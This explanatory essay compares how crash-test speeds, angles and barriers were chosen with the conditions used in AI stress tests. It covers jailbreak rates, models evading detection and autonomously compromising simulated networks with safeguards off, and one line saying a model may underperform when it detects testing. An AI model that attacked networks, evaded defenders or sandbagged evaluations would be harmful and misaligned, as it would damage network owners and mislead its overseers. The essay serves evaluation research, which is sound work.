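# Setting Severity Levels for AI Stress Tests: What Vehicle Crash Tests Show

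## What a severity level is, in crash tests and in AI tests

A crash test is a deliberate collision that measures how well a vehicle protects the people inside it. In an AI stress test, testers put an AI system under deliberately hard conditions to find failures or dangerous capabilities. Test severity is how demanding the conditions are, and in both cases somebody has to choose them. For a car, they are the speed, the angle, the barrier and the dummy (the instrumented, human-shaped device that stands in for an occupant). For an AI system, they are how many attempts the testers get, what tools and how much time they have, and who plays the user.

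A few institutions set the severity levels for car crash tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US, and its Standard 208 specifies how well a car must protect its occupants in a crash to be sold there. NHTSA also runs a New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which crashes new models and publishes star ratings for buyers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and grades cars from Good to Poor. Euro NCAP gives star ratings to new cars in Europe.

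### A crash test from start to finish

On April 8, 2025, a contract laboratory in East Liberty, Ohio, crashed a new Nissan Murano SUV into a rigid barrier for NHTSA's rating program (Shultz, 2025, *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test*). The car weighed 2,144 kg with its dummies and ballast, and the barrier carried 160 force sensors. The target speed was 56.3 km/h (35 mph), and the car hit the barrier at 56.66 km/h. A dummy the size of an average man sat in the driver's seat, with one the size of a small woman next to it, and both wore seat belts.

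NHTSA says this set-up represents an accident on a two-lane road in which an oncoming driver starts to fall asleep and veers into your lane. It says hitting a fixed wall at 35 mph is equivalent to a head-on collision between two similar cars, each travelling at 35 mph. Engineers usually express a crash's severity as delta-V, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the crash. The Murano bounced off the wall and came to rest about 1.85 metres from it, so its delta-V was slightly higher than its impact speed.

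The instruments recorded 102 channels of data. The best-known number calculated from them is the head injury criterion. Analysts find the worst stretch of at most 15 milliseconds in the record of the head's acceleration, take the average acceleration over that stretch in multiples of gravity, raise it to the power 2.5, and multiply by the length of the stretch in seconds. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration makes the result more than five times as large. *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the limit at 700. A limit of this kind is an injury criterion, and a car fails if a reading exceeds it. The Murano's readings were all well within their limits.

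| Reading | Driver dummy | Limit | Passenger dummy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion | 186 | 700 | 373 | 700 |
| Chest compression | 17 mm | 63 mm | 15 mm | 52 mm |
| Neck injury index | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Highest force on a thigh bone | 2,058 N | 10,008 N | 1,913 N | 6,805 N |

For a rating, NHTSA goes further than a pass-or-fail test would and uses injury risk curves to turn the readings into probabilities of injury. It weights the results of the frontal, side and rollover tests by the share of real injuries that each type of crash causes, combines them, and compares the total with the average for all vehicles. An overall rating of five stars means that the risk of injury is much lower than average.

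### An AI stress test in the same order

The simplest AI example is a hypothetical one from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), in which a regulator has to test a talking toy for children. The model is the chatbot inside the toy, and its task is to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. The regulator has written six requests. Three count as dangerous, including a plain request for help building a bomb and a disguised one that asks for help with a play about bomb building. The other three, such as a question about how to build a tent, are harmless.

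The example doesn't specify the tools or the number of attempts, so we assume the mildest case, in which each request is sent once, in a fresh conversation, and the toy has no internet access. The simulated user, a scripted or model-generated stand-in for a real person, is a child, though only the mentions of grandma and school assignments suggest this. A grader, either a person or another model, compares each reply with an answer key. The score is the number of replies that match, and the pass mark, say six out of six, corresponds to the injury criterion in a crash test.

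The key is open to argument. It counts a request for a recipe for "explosive bomb cakes" as dangerous, but a different grader might well judge it safe. A force sensor in a dummy's thigh leaves less room for opinion, although engineers dispute where some of the limits should be.

A score of six out of six may mean very little here, because all three dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the harmless ones do. A model that had learned only to refuse requests containing that word would get the same score, and it might then answer a child who asked for bomb-building instructions without saying "help". In a more severe version of the test, testers would reword each request, repeat it hundreds of times, or have a skilled person search for a wording that gets the model to answer. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort they put into bringing out what a model can do. Some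 of this effort is already routine. Time reported in 2024 that virtually all major AI labs "red-team" their models before release, meaning that people systematically try to make them misbehave.

### How hard the test is, and how bad the outcome is

"Severity" also has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Harm severity is how bad the outcome is if the failure happens in real use. Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable), according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2006).

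A test's severity can be very different from the severity of the harm it exposes. Stanovsky and colleagues cite the case of a home assistant that told a 10-year-old to touch a live plug with a penny after she asked it for a playful challenge. She made one innocent request and used no tricks, which is about as mild as test conditions get, but the outcome could have been fatal. A team of experts that spends a week getting a model to swear, on the other hand, is running a very severe test for a trivial harm.

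### A legal minimum and a consumer rating

Standard 208 is a legal minimum, and manufacturers must certify that every car they sell in the United States complies with it. A car that slightly exceeds the limits fails, as does one that collapses. For current cars, belted dummies have to stay within the limits in a wall crash at any speed up to 35 mph, and unbelted dummies at any speed between 20 and 25 mph. Ratings assess cars beyond the legal minimum. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* describes a program that accepts only road-legal cars and updates its requirements every three years.

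In the United States, the legal frontal crash test with belted dummies used to run at up to 30 mph, while the NCAP test ran at 35. NHTSA then raised the legal test to NCAP's speed, from September 2007 for the average-man dummy and from September 2009 for the small-woman dummy. NCAP still gives buyers a grade based on the estimated risk of injury, whereas the legal test only determines whether the dummy readings stayed under the limits.

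### What goes wrong when the level is wrong

A pass at 25 mph is poor evidence about 35 mph. The energy a car has to absorb grows with the square of its speed, so the faster crash involves about twice as much. IIHS's *New crash tests show modest speed increases can have deadly consequences* (2021) reports the effects of a proportionally equal increase, from 40 to 56 mph. IIHS, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and the dummy maker Humanetics crashed three 2010 Honda CR-Vs, a model with IIHS's top rating, in the same way at 40, 50 and 56 mph. At 40 mph the driver's space stayed almost intact. At 50 the dummy's head went through the airbag and its face hit the steering wheel. At 56 the sensors also registered severe neck injuries, and fractures of the lower leg were likely. With only one car tested at each speed, the results don't show where between 40 and 50 mph the protection failed, but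 a buyer who knew only the top rating would have had no warning of the failure.

The number of attempts can matter as much for an AI system as speed does for a car. A chatbot's replies usually involve some chance, so a request it refuses today may succeed tomorrow. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in a thousand times, it will almost always pass a test with a single attempt. If the chance of failure on each attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or 63% for this model over a thousand attempts. Over a million attempts, it would fail about a thousand times. Real attempts are not quite independent, since someone who is refused tends to change the wording, which often makes failure more likely.

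A severity level set too low misses real failures, but setting it too high can lead designers to put their effort into events that hardly ever happen. When NHTSA proposed the 35 mph test for the small-woman dummy, it estimated that the change would prevent five or six deaths a year. IIHS, which supports crash testing, objected that the agency had offered little compelling evidence that the resulting design changes would matter in real crashes. General Motors warned that restraints stiff enough for the faster test could hurt older and frailer people in milder crashes. NHTSA conceded that the direct benefits were relatively small but adopted the rule anyway. A toy maker could make a similar mistake by spending its whole safety budget on week-long expert attacks and neglecting to test what happens when a child asks for a challenge.

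General Motors' warning is also relevant to the assumption that a harder test covers all the easier ones. Stanovsky and colleagues rely on this assumption when they argue from Newton's second law that a car that withstands a crash at one speed will withstand a crash at any lower speed. This is a fair approximation for the car's structure, but it is less certain for the occupants, who also depend on how the belt and airbag behave. Standard 208 does not require the assumption, because its limits apply at every speed up to the maximum.

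### Why AI proposals borrow the crash test

Crash tests appeal to people who worry about AI because they seem to have worked without much compulsion. The CNN reporter Duffy credits independent testing since the mid-1990s with pushing carmakers to make changes that have saved thousands of lives a year. In AARP's *What Do Vehicle Safety Ratings Actually Mean?*, Joe Young of IIHS says the risk of dying in a frontal crash is 46% lower in a car rated Good than in one rated Poor. Those cars may differ in other ways too, which could explain some of the gap. Carmakers plainly respond to the tests. Every new vehicle since 2013 has earned a Good rating in the 40 mph test that IIHS introduced in 1995.

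Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, traces the method to crash researchers in the 1950s, who tested specific features, gave carmakers the results and let pressure on the companies grow. He wants a similar body for AI. A new institute for children's AI safety also describes its approach as "modelled on independent crash-test ratings", but it has yet to explain what a crash test for a chatbot would be, according to a Euronews report quoted by Gruber (2026).

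Frazier grants that the comparison has limits. Car crashes are immediate and visible, and the public understands what causes them, while some harms from AI may build up over years. Other differences matter more for choosing a severity level.

People who attack AI systems change their approach when an attack fails, whereas the wall in a crash test stays the same. Criminals already search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards. An attack that takes an expert a week to find may take a novice a minute once someone has posted it online, so the same test conditions can go from extreme to ordinary even if the model hasn't changed.

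An AI model may also change after testing. Toyota redesigned its 4Runner for 2025, and IIHS's *2026 Toyota 4Runner* carries over a rating from a 2025 vehicle, which is reasonable when the design is the same. But an AI developer can alter a model or its filters in an afternoon and keep the name.

Cars also fail in fewer ways. NHTSA can concentrate on frontal, side and rollover tests because those types account for most crashes on American roads. The same AI model may tutor a child and write software for a bank, and its deployment distribution, the mix of users, requests and settings it meets, has no such short list of main types. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that no set of test questions, however large, can show how a model will behave in future, because nobody has a causal theory of these models to connect one result with the next. That is probably too strong, since a large random sample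 of real requests would give a usable estimate of the failure rate without any theory of the mechanism, provided that next month's requests and model resemble this month's. Adaptive attackers and frequent updates make that condition hard to meet.

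## How speeds, angles and barriers were chosen for crash tests

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts, with no crash test. Many people left the belts unfastened. On November 3, 1970, the National Highway Safety Bureau (1970), NHTSA's predecessor, announced that cars would soon have to protect front-seat occupants without any action on their part. Manufacturers could use air bags, self-fastening belts or any other device that worked. The Bureau would judge the devices by crashes with dummies.

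Carmakers challenged the rule in court, and the appeals court described the test conditions in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). For "complete passive protection", a car had to keep the dummies within the injury criteria when it ran straight into a fixed barrier at 30 mph, when it hit a fixed barrier at an angle of 30 degrees to either side, and when a moving barrier hit it from the side at 20 mph. In a 30 mph rollover, no part of a dummy could end up outside the car.

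The agency wanted every new car to meet the full set by August 1975, but it kept postponing its deadlines. *Review of Four Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Joksch and Reidy, 1977) found that no manufacturer had met the full set. The 30 mph frontal crash remained the core of the standard.

### Why 30 mph

The Bureau didn't explain why it picked 30 mph over 25 or 40. Its director, Douglas Toms, seems to have seen the number as a first step, since he expected to raise it, probably to 40 mph, within a year or two. But the required test speed stayed at 30 mph for more than three decades.

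The circumstances suggest some reasons for starting at 30 mph. The law required safety standards to be "practicable", so the Bureau could not demand a speed that no foreseeable car would survive. The carmakers argued that the agency had set its injury limits with air bags in mind, and the court found nothing in the record to contradict them. The speed was also familiar, because another federal standard from 1967 already used a 30 mph barrier crash to check how far the steering column moved back towards the driver.

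Once the 30 mph test speed was in the federal rules, others copied it. *What is the basis for the 30-mph frontal-impact requirement of WC19?*, a page from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, explains that WC19, the standard for wheelchairs used as vehicle seats, took its speed from the federal rules for cars and child seats. Copying the speed makes results easier to compare, but it adds no evidence that the original choice was right.

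NHTSA's engineers soon produced evidence that 30 mph was too low. Carter (1972), in *Passive Protection at 50 Miles Per Hour*, reported their estimates of how fast a car would have to hit a flat barrier to match the severity of real frontal crashes. About 38% of the deaths and 64% of the injuries occurred in crashes equivalent to less than 30 mph, and 94% and 98% in crashes equivalent to less than 50 mph. General Motors' and Ford's own estimates for deaths were reasonably close. By these estimates, even perfect protection up to 30 mph would have failed to prevent more than 60% of frontal deaths. Carter concluded that protection at 50 mph was feasible and worth the cost, but NHTSA never required it.

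The crash data behind such estimates were poor. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automobile Collision Data* (1975), a review for Congress, found them inadequate for setting standards. NHTSA had too few crash reports, and those it had leaned towards severe injuries and rarely contained a usable measure of how violent the crash had been. Statistics had shown a benefit for only four of the 40 safety standards then in force. The review quoted B. J. Campbell of the University of North Carolina, who pointed out that researchers know the physics of a laboratory crash but not what injuries a person would have suffered, while the reverse is true of real crashes. The Bureau therefore probably couldn't have derived its speed from accident records in 1970, even if it had wanted to. People who set conditions for AI stress tests have a similar problem when they know how a model behaved in the laboratory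 but have few records of what happened to its users.

Carter wrote that researchers favoured a flat, rigid wall because the crash is repeatable and shows how the car behaves without the complications of a second moving or deforming object. NHTSA researchers rejected using an ordinary car as the target in legal tests, although it would look more realistic. Hollowell, Gabler and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *Review of Potential Test Procedures for FMVSS No. 208* that the chosen model would eventually go out of production, and that its weight and stiffness would vary with the engine and other equipment.

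### The 35 mph rating test

In 1972 Congress told the government to give car buyers information about crash protection, and NHTSA began its NCAP tests in 1979. A rating is useful only if some cars do better than others, so the agency needed a speed that the best designs could withstand and weaker ones could not.

NHTSA looked for a test speed by crashing three 1980 Chevrolet Citations, a model it considered among the safest on the market, into a rigid wall. At 48 mph, the passenger compartment was severely distorted and the driver dummy's head injury reading was 4,167, when the limit under the version of the criterion then in use was 1,000. At 40 mph, the reading was 1,039 and the fuel system failed. At 35 mph, the reading was 845 and the car passed. NHTSA chose 35 mph. It had also received advice not to make the test so severe that a whole class of vehicles would fail.

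A moving car's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so a 35 mph crash involves 36% more energy than a 30 mph crash ((35/30)² = 1.36). Nearly all of that energy goes into crushing the front of the car.

The forces on the occupants also rise with the square of the speed. If a car travelling at speed *v* stops at a steady rate over a distance *d*, its deceleration is *v*²/(2*d*). Carter put the crushable distance ahead of the passenger compartment at two to three feet for most cars of the time. The table assumes 2.5 feet and a perfectly steady stop, which no real car achieves.

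| Impact speed | Energy compared with 30 mph | Deceleration over 2.5 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 1.00 | 12 g |
| 35 mph | 1.36 | 16 g |
| 40 mph | 1.78 | 21 g |
| 50 mph | 2.78 | 33 g |

A real car also crushes further in a faster crash, which softens the stop but uses up the space in front of the occupants. The Citation's front end crushed by about 21 inches at 35 mph and 40 inches at 48 mph, an 88% increase, the same as the increase in energy. The firewall, the panel between the engine and the occupants' feet, moved back 8 inches in the slower crash and 21 inches in the faster one.

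NHTSA crashed 13 models at 35 mph in 1979. Of the 26 dummies in the front seats, 14 had readings above the Standard 208 limits. Only four cars kept both dummies within the limits, so the speed did separate the cars, although most failed. Manufacturers responded by redesigning front structures and restraints. By about 1990, the driver's head injury reading in small and midsize cars had fallen by around 40%. Whether the test resembles the crashes that injure most people is disputed.

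Other countries adopted the American conditions. Australia's rating program, ANCAP, published its first results in 1993 from a single full-width test at 56 km/h (35 mph).

When the legal test reached the same speed as the rating test, the consumer group Public Citizen urged NHTSA to make the rating test faster than the legal one again, partly because crashes at 40 to 60 mph caused a significant share of deaths in frontal crashes. After considering alternatives for a year, NHTSA announced in *Frontal New Car Assessment Program* (2005) that it would keep the full-width barrier and the 35 mph speed.

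### Hitting part of the front

By then other testers had made their tests harder by changing which part of the car hit the barrier. They did this because frontal crashes injure people in two main ways. The occupants may stop too abruptly, or parts of the car may be pushed into the space where they sit (engineers call this intrusion).

Hollowell and colleagues compared how different tests produce these effects. A full-width wall loads the entire front of the car at once, so the car stops very quickly, but intrusion is usually less than 15 cm. In an offset crash, only one side of the front hits the barrier, so less of the structure absorbs the energy. That part crushes further, so the car slows more gently, but intrusion usually exceeds 15 cm. In American crash records, injury was substantially more likely above that figure. The angled wall in the 1970 and 1971 rules has a similar effect to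 an offset barrier, so the government's tests had covered intrusion to some extent.

The two dangers also call for different designs. Engineers soften the front of a car to make the stop gentler, and they strengthen the structure around the occupants to prevent intrusion. A car can therefore do well in a full-width crash and badly in an offset one at a similar speed. A fast enough wall test would crush the passenger compartment, as it did in the Citation, but it would still load both sides of the car evenly, which many real collisions don't.

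In IIHS's 40 mph offset test of 1995, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier with a crushable aluminium face, which stands in for the front of another car. IIHS still runs its frontal tests at 40 mph, and people often ask why, since American drivers regularly do 70 on the motorway. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS: Here's Why We Don't Crash Test at More Than 40 MPH* reports the head of IIHS's test centre as saying that the speeds match the median for real crashes that cause severe injuries. The Drive quotes a similar explanation, that the speed captures the middle of the distribution. The median is a defensible choice, but about half of the crashes that cause severe injuries are faster than the test.

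The British and Swedish governments backed a European test with the same speed and overlap, and Euro NCAP adopted it. The first results, in 1997, covered seven small hatchbacks. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that none scored more than three stars out of five and the Rover 100 scored one. The front of the Rover's interior caved in, the ignition switch hit the driver dummy's leg, and the dummy's head missed the airbag and struck the pillar beside the windscreen. The Singapore motoring magazine Torque reports that leading carmakers criticised the test as so severe that four stars were "impossible". Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later.

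That episode is good evidence against the carmakers' claim, because a production car met the level almost immediately. It doesn't show that the level was right for saving lives, because that depends on how often such crashes happen and how the redesigned cars perform in other collisions.

The European Union made an offset test part of its law in December 1996, at 56 km/h (35 mph), compared with 64 km/h (40 mph) in Euro NCAP's version. The United States had been researching similar tests since the early 1990s, but NHTSA (2005) withdrew its proposal to require one. The agency's preliminary estimate was that the test could prevent 1,300 to 8,000 moderate or worse leg injuries a year. But when NHTSA crashed vehicles into each other, it found that design changes that helped some SUVs in the offset test could make them more dangerous to people in the other car. A rating program that grades each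 car by how its own occupants fare can easily miss this kind of harm.

### The small-overlap and heavier side tests

As cars improved, IIHS's 40% overlap test stopped distinguishing between them, but people continued to die in frontal crashes in cars rated Good. IIHS reported in a 2009 study that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in the front seats of these cars involved only a small overlap, in which the outer corner of the car hit another vehicle, a tree or a pole.

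Most of the energy in a frontal crash goes into two beams that run from the front of the car towards the passenger compartment. An object that strikes the outer corner can miss both beams. The force then goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the pillar ahead of the door, and may push the wheel back towards the driver's feet.

IIHS researchers crashed cars into each other, some straight and some at an angle, and into a barrier, to find out whether a single barrier test could capture the important features of most real small-overlap crashes. The test that IIHS launched in 2012 uses a rigid barrier and a 25% overlap at 40 mph, the same speed as in the earlier 40% overlap test. Of the 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars tested in the first round, two were rated Good, one Acceptable, four Marginal and four Poor. Expensive models that had excelled in the 40% test did badly when the barrier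 moved a short distance outwards, with no increase in speed. Some manufacturers then reinforced only the driver's side, and IIHS later added a passenger-side test.

IIHS raised the energy of its side crash test but kept the basic geometry. The original test, introduced in 2003, sent a 1,500 kg barrier into the side of a stationary car at 50 km/h (31 mph). Almost all new cars eventually earned a Good rating, but side crashes still caused nearly a quarter of deaths in passenger vehicles. IIHS found that many serious side crashes involving well-rated cars were more severe than its test. Striking vehicles had also become heavier, as more people bought SUVs and pickups.

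The side-impact test IIHS introduced in 2021 uses a 1,900 kg barrier at 60 km/h (37 mph), while the old test used a 1,500 kg barrier at 50 km/h. The new barrier has (1,900/1,500) × (60/50)² = 1.82 times the kinetic energy of the old one. The higher speed alone would add 44%, and the greater mass alone would add 27%. IIHS also redesigned the striking face to behave more like the front of a modern SUV or pickup. Of the first 20 small SUVs it tested, IIHS rated one Good, nine Acceptable, eight Marginal and two Poor.

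### From crash records to a test level

Researchers developed the 2012 and 2021 tests by studying people who died or were seriously injured in cars that score well in existing tests, a method that was hardly available in 1970. If these cases have something in common, such as damage outside the main beams or a heavy striking vehicle, they suggest a condition that the tests leave out. The equivalent for AI systems would be a file of cases in which models that had passed their stress tests failed seriously in real use, with enough detail to reconstruct what the user did.

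The researchers next reproduce the crash with real vehicles and check that the damage and the dummy readings resemble the cases in the file. They then look for a simpler barrier test that has the same features and that laboratories can repeat for every model.

The records narrow the range of possible levels but don't settle on one. Testers also want a speed, overlap or barrier weight at which current cars get different results, because a test that every car passes or every car fails doesn't help a buyer choose. NHTSA did this openly with the Citation when it chose a speed that a good car of 1980 could survive. Grades varied widely in IIHS's first small-overlap and updated side tests, which suggests that IIHS had found a useful level for comparing cars at the time.

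A level chosen this way partly reflects what manufacturers can already build, and people may still be dying in faster crashes that no affordable car could withstand. The level also goes out of date as designs improve. Testers then have to return to the crash records to see what harm remains. To address it, they may need a heavier barrier, as they did for side crashes, or a test that hits a different part of the car at the same speed.

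## What makes an AI stress test harder

IIHS could describe how much harder it had made its side test by giving the barrier's mass and speed and the 82% increase in energy. AI testers have no single quantity like speed to adjust, but they can change the number of attempts, the time and computing budget, the tools and internet access, the information the model starts with, its safeguards, the defenders it faces, the length of the interaction, and the elicitation effort.

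Conditions that make a task harder for an AI model can make the developer's safety claim easier to defend. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into company networks. More attempts and better tools make the task easier for the model, so they make the claim harder to defend. A well-protected network does the opposite. A break-in is therefore most worrying when the network was well protected, and a failed attack is most reassuring when the model had many attempts and good tools. Crash tests don't have this complication, because a higher speed is harder both on the car and on the manufacturer's claim that the car is safe.

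### Attempts, time and computing power

The simplest way to help a model is to let it work longer or try again. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models before and after their release, has measured how much this helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, its researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They counted the budget in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

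The researchers raised each benchmark's budget above its usual level and let the models submit new answers up to 999 times. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same budget, giving credit if any of the ten succeeded. The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where the 0.3 is in points on the benchmark's own scale.

| Benchmark | Larger budget | Repeated answers | Same budget split into ten runs |
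|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The researchers increased some budgets much more than others. They nearly doubled an already generous budget for SWE-Bench Pro, but raised the one for Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Even so, some effects are large enough to change a reader's conclusions about a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% when the researchers split the same number of tokens into ten runs.

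What the model learns between attempts also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback most realistic where an outside check exists, as when a programmer runs code to see if it works. A patient asking for medical advice usually has no such check.

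The right budget depends on whom the testers are worried about. High-budget tests indicate what a well-funded group could do with the model, and low-budget tests indicate what an ordinary criminal could do.

### Tools, internet access and starting information

A model with access to a command line can run a program, see the error message and fix the mistake. Without one, it can only write the program without testing it. McFadyen and colleagues provided tools on three of their benchmarks and none on the other two, so their results don't isolate the effect of tools. Internet access lets a model look up what it doesn't know, and it would also give the talking toy new ways to cause trouble.

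Withholding tools restricts a capable model less than it restricts a weak one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that two OpenAI models built or repaired their own tools during the institute's latest network test.

Starting information includes what the model learned in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of those two models, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on a company blog. The score was probably lower partly because the model's training data included information about the older flaws, though the recent ones may also be harder to exploit.

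### Safeguards and defenders

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, 8.5% of hacking requests got past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, compared with 41% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers can leave the safeguards on to learn what a customer could get out of the product, or switch them off to learn what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the model.

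A test is harder for the model when defenders are watching the network it attacks, because it must also avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on tasks that simulate network attacks, but only 52% on tasks that require evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 94% and 51%, so the newer model was better at attacking but hardly any better at hiding. This weakness would not hold the model back in a network that nobody is watching.

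### Long interactions and skilled testers

A long conversation gives a user more chances to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. But length can also make a model worse at its task. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They gave credit for the best answer, which would overstate performance if a real user would act on the last one.

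Elicitation is the hardest condition to specify. Skilled testers write better instructions and build software around the model that helps it plan and check its work. They may also train it further on the kind of task being tested. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set-up for every model and describe their results as a conservative lower bound, because custom set-ups can raise scores substantially.

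A developer that wants a reassuring result has a reason not to test its model very hard. Crash laboratories have less room for this, since the engineers' hopes don't change the force of a 35 mph impact with a wall. The model may also underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The AI Security Institute combines these conditions in simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. The model has to complete many steps on its own to get from a starting point to a final objective.

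The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

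Most of the conditions favoured the model. The network was small and weakly defended, the institute had deliberately left a route through it, and the model started with access to it. No one was defending the network during the test, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, much as IIHS's 40% overlap test had stopped distinguishing between cars. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later solved the institute's other range, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

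The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It follows standard defensive practices, experts reviewed its design, and nobody deliberately left a way in.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

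GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's news explainer *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made the task hard. The models had no internet access, login details or human help, and they faced automated security controls as well as the hardened design.

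Other conditions made the test easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and there was no security team to detect intruders and respond. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less of a network to get through.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining an initial foothold. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should show how much the error mattered.

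The same conditions also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because it failed even with extra access and no safeguards. But the institute cautions that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### When a model has to be right every time

The repeated attempts discussed so far gave the model more chances to succeed, but testers can also require it to succeed every time. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions.

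The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they all scored 100%. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related versions, they averaged 86%. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between the two ways of counting was 80 percentage points.

Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time has an 89% chance of being right four times in a row (0.97⁴) and a 61% chance of being right sixteen times in a row. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads a picture once will often misread it again, so scores usually fall more slowly than this.

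Testers have to choose a scoring rule that fits the harm. A hacker needs only one success, so a test of hacking ability should score the best of many attempts. A talking toy has to refuse every child who asks how to build a bomb, so it should fail if it gives even one bad answer when the request is repeated or reworded. A toy that refuses only requests containing the word "help" would also fail under this rule.

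The researchers kept a question for their starting set only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often these models handle simple questions reliably in everyday use. IIHS similarly built its small-overlap test around crashes that had killed people in well-rated cars. The test's difficulty also depends on its mix of questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only version would probably have been much easier.

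### Comparing two results

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The AI Security Institute found that the same model beat a hardened network, Zero Energy, in all 11 completed runs. Both findings may well be correct, because "hardened" doesn't specify a level of defence, and Irregular's targets may have had defences that Zero Energy lacked. The institute's models also started with access they weren't supposed to have. Readers can't tell from the two headline results alone which difference mattered.

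The thresholds companies set for themselves are vague in the same way. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category for hacking if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The institute says its results support that rating for both Astra models. But the definition does not specify how much the attack may cost, where in the network the model begins or whether anyone is watching, so two careful testers could apply it to the same model and disagree.

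Testers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing a short table with every result. Here is one for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

| Condition | What testers should state | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number of runs, and how many successes count | 12 runs, each counted separately |
| Time and budget | Limits, and what was used | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |
| Tools and internet | What the model could use | No internet; the model could build its own tools |
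| Starting information | The goal, and any access or hints | High-level goal, no login details, more internal access than intended |
| Safeguards | On, partly on or off | Off |
| Defences | Protection of the target, and who responds | Hardened network with automated controls, but no security team |
| Length | One exchange or many steps | Many steps in one run, at least 5 hours 18 minutes |
| Elicitation | Human help, prompts, custom software, extra training | No human help during a run |

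### Whether the conditions fit on one scale

A regulator might object that eight rows are not a severity level. If the rows can't be added up, nobody can say that one test is 20% harder than another, or perhaps even that it is harder at all. The institute itself can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

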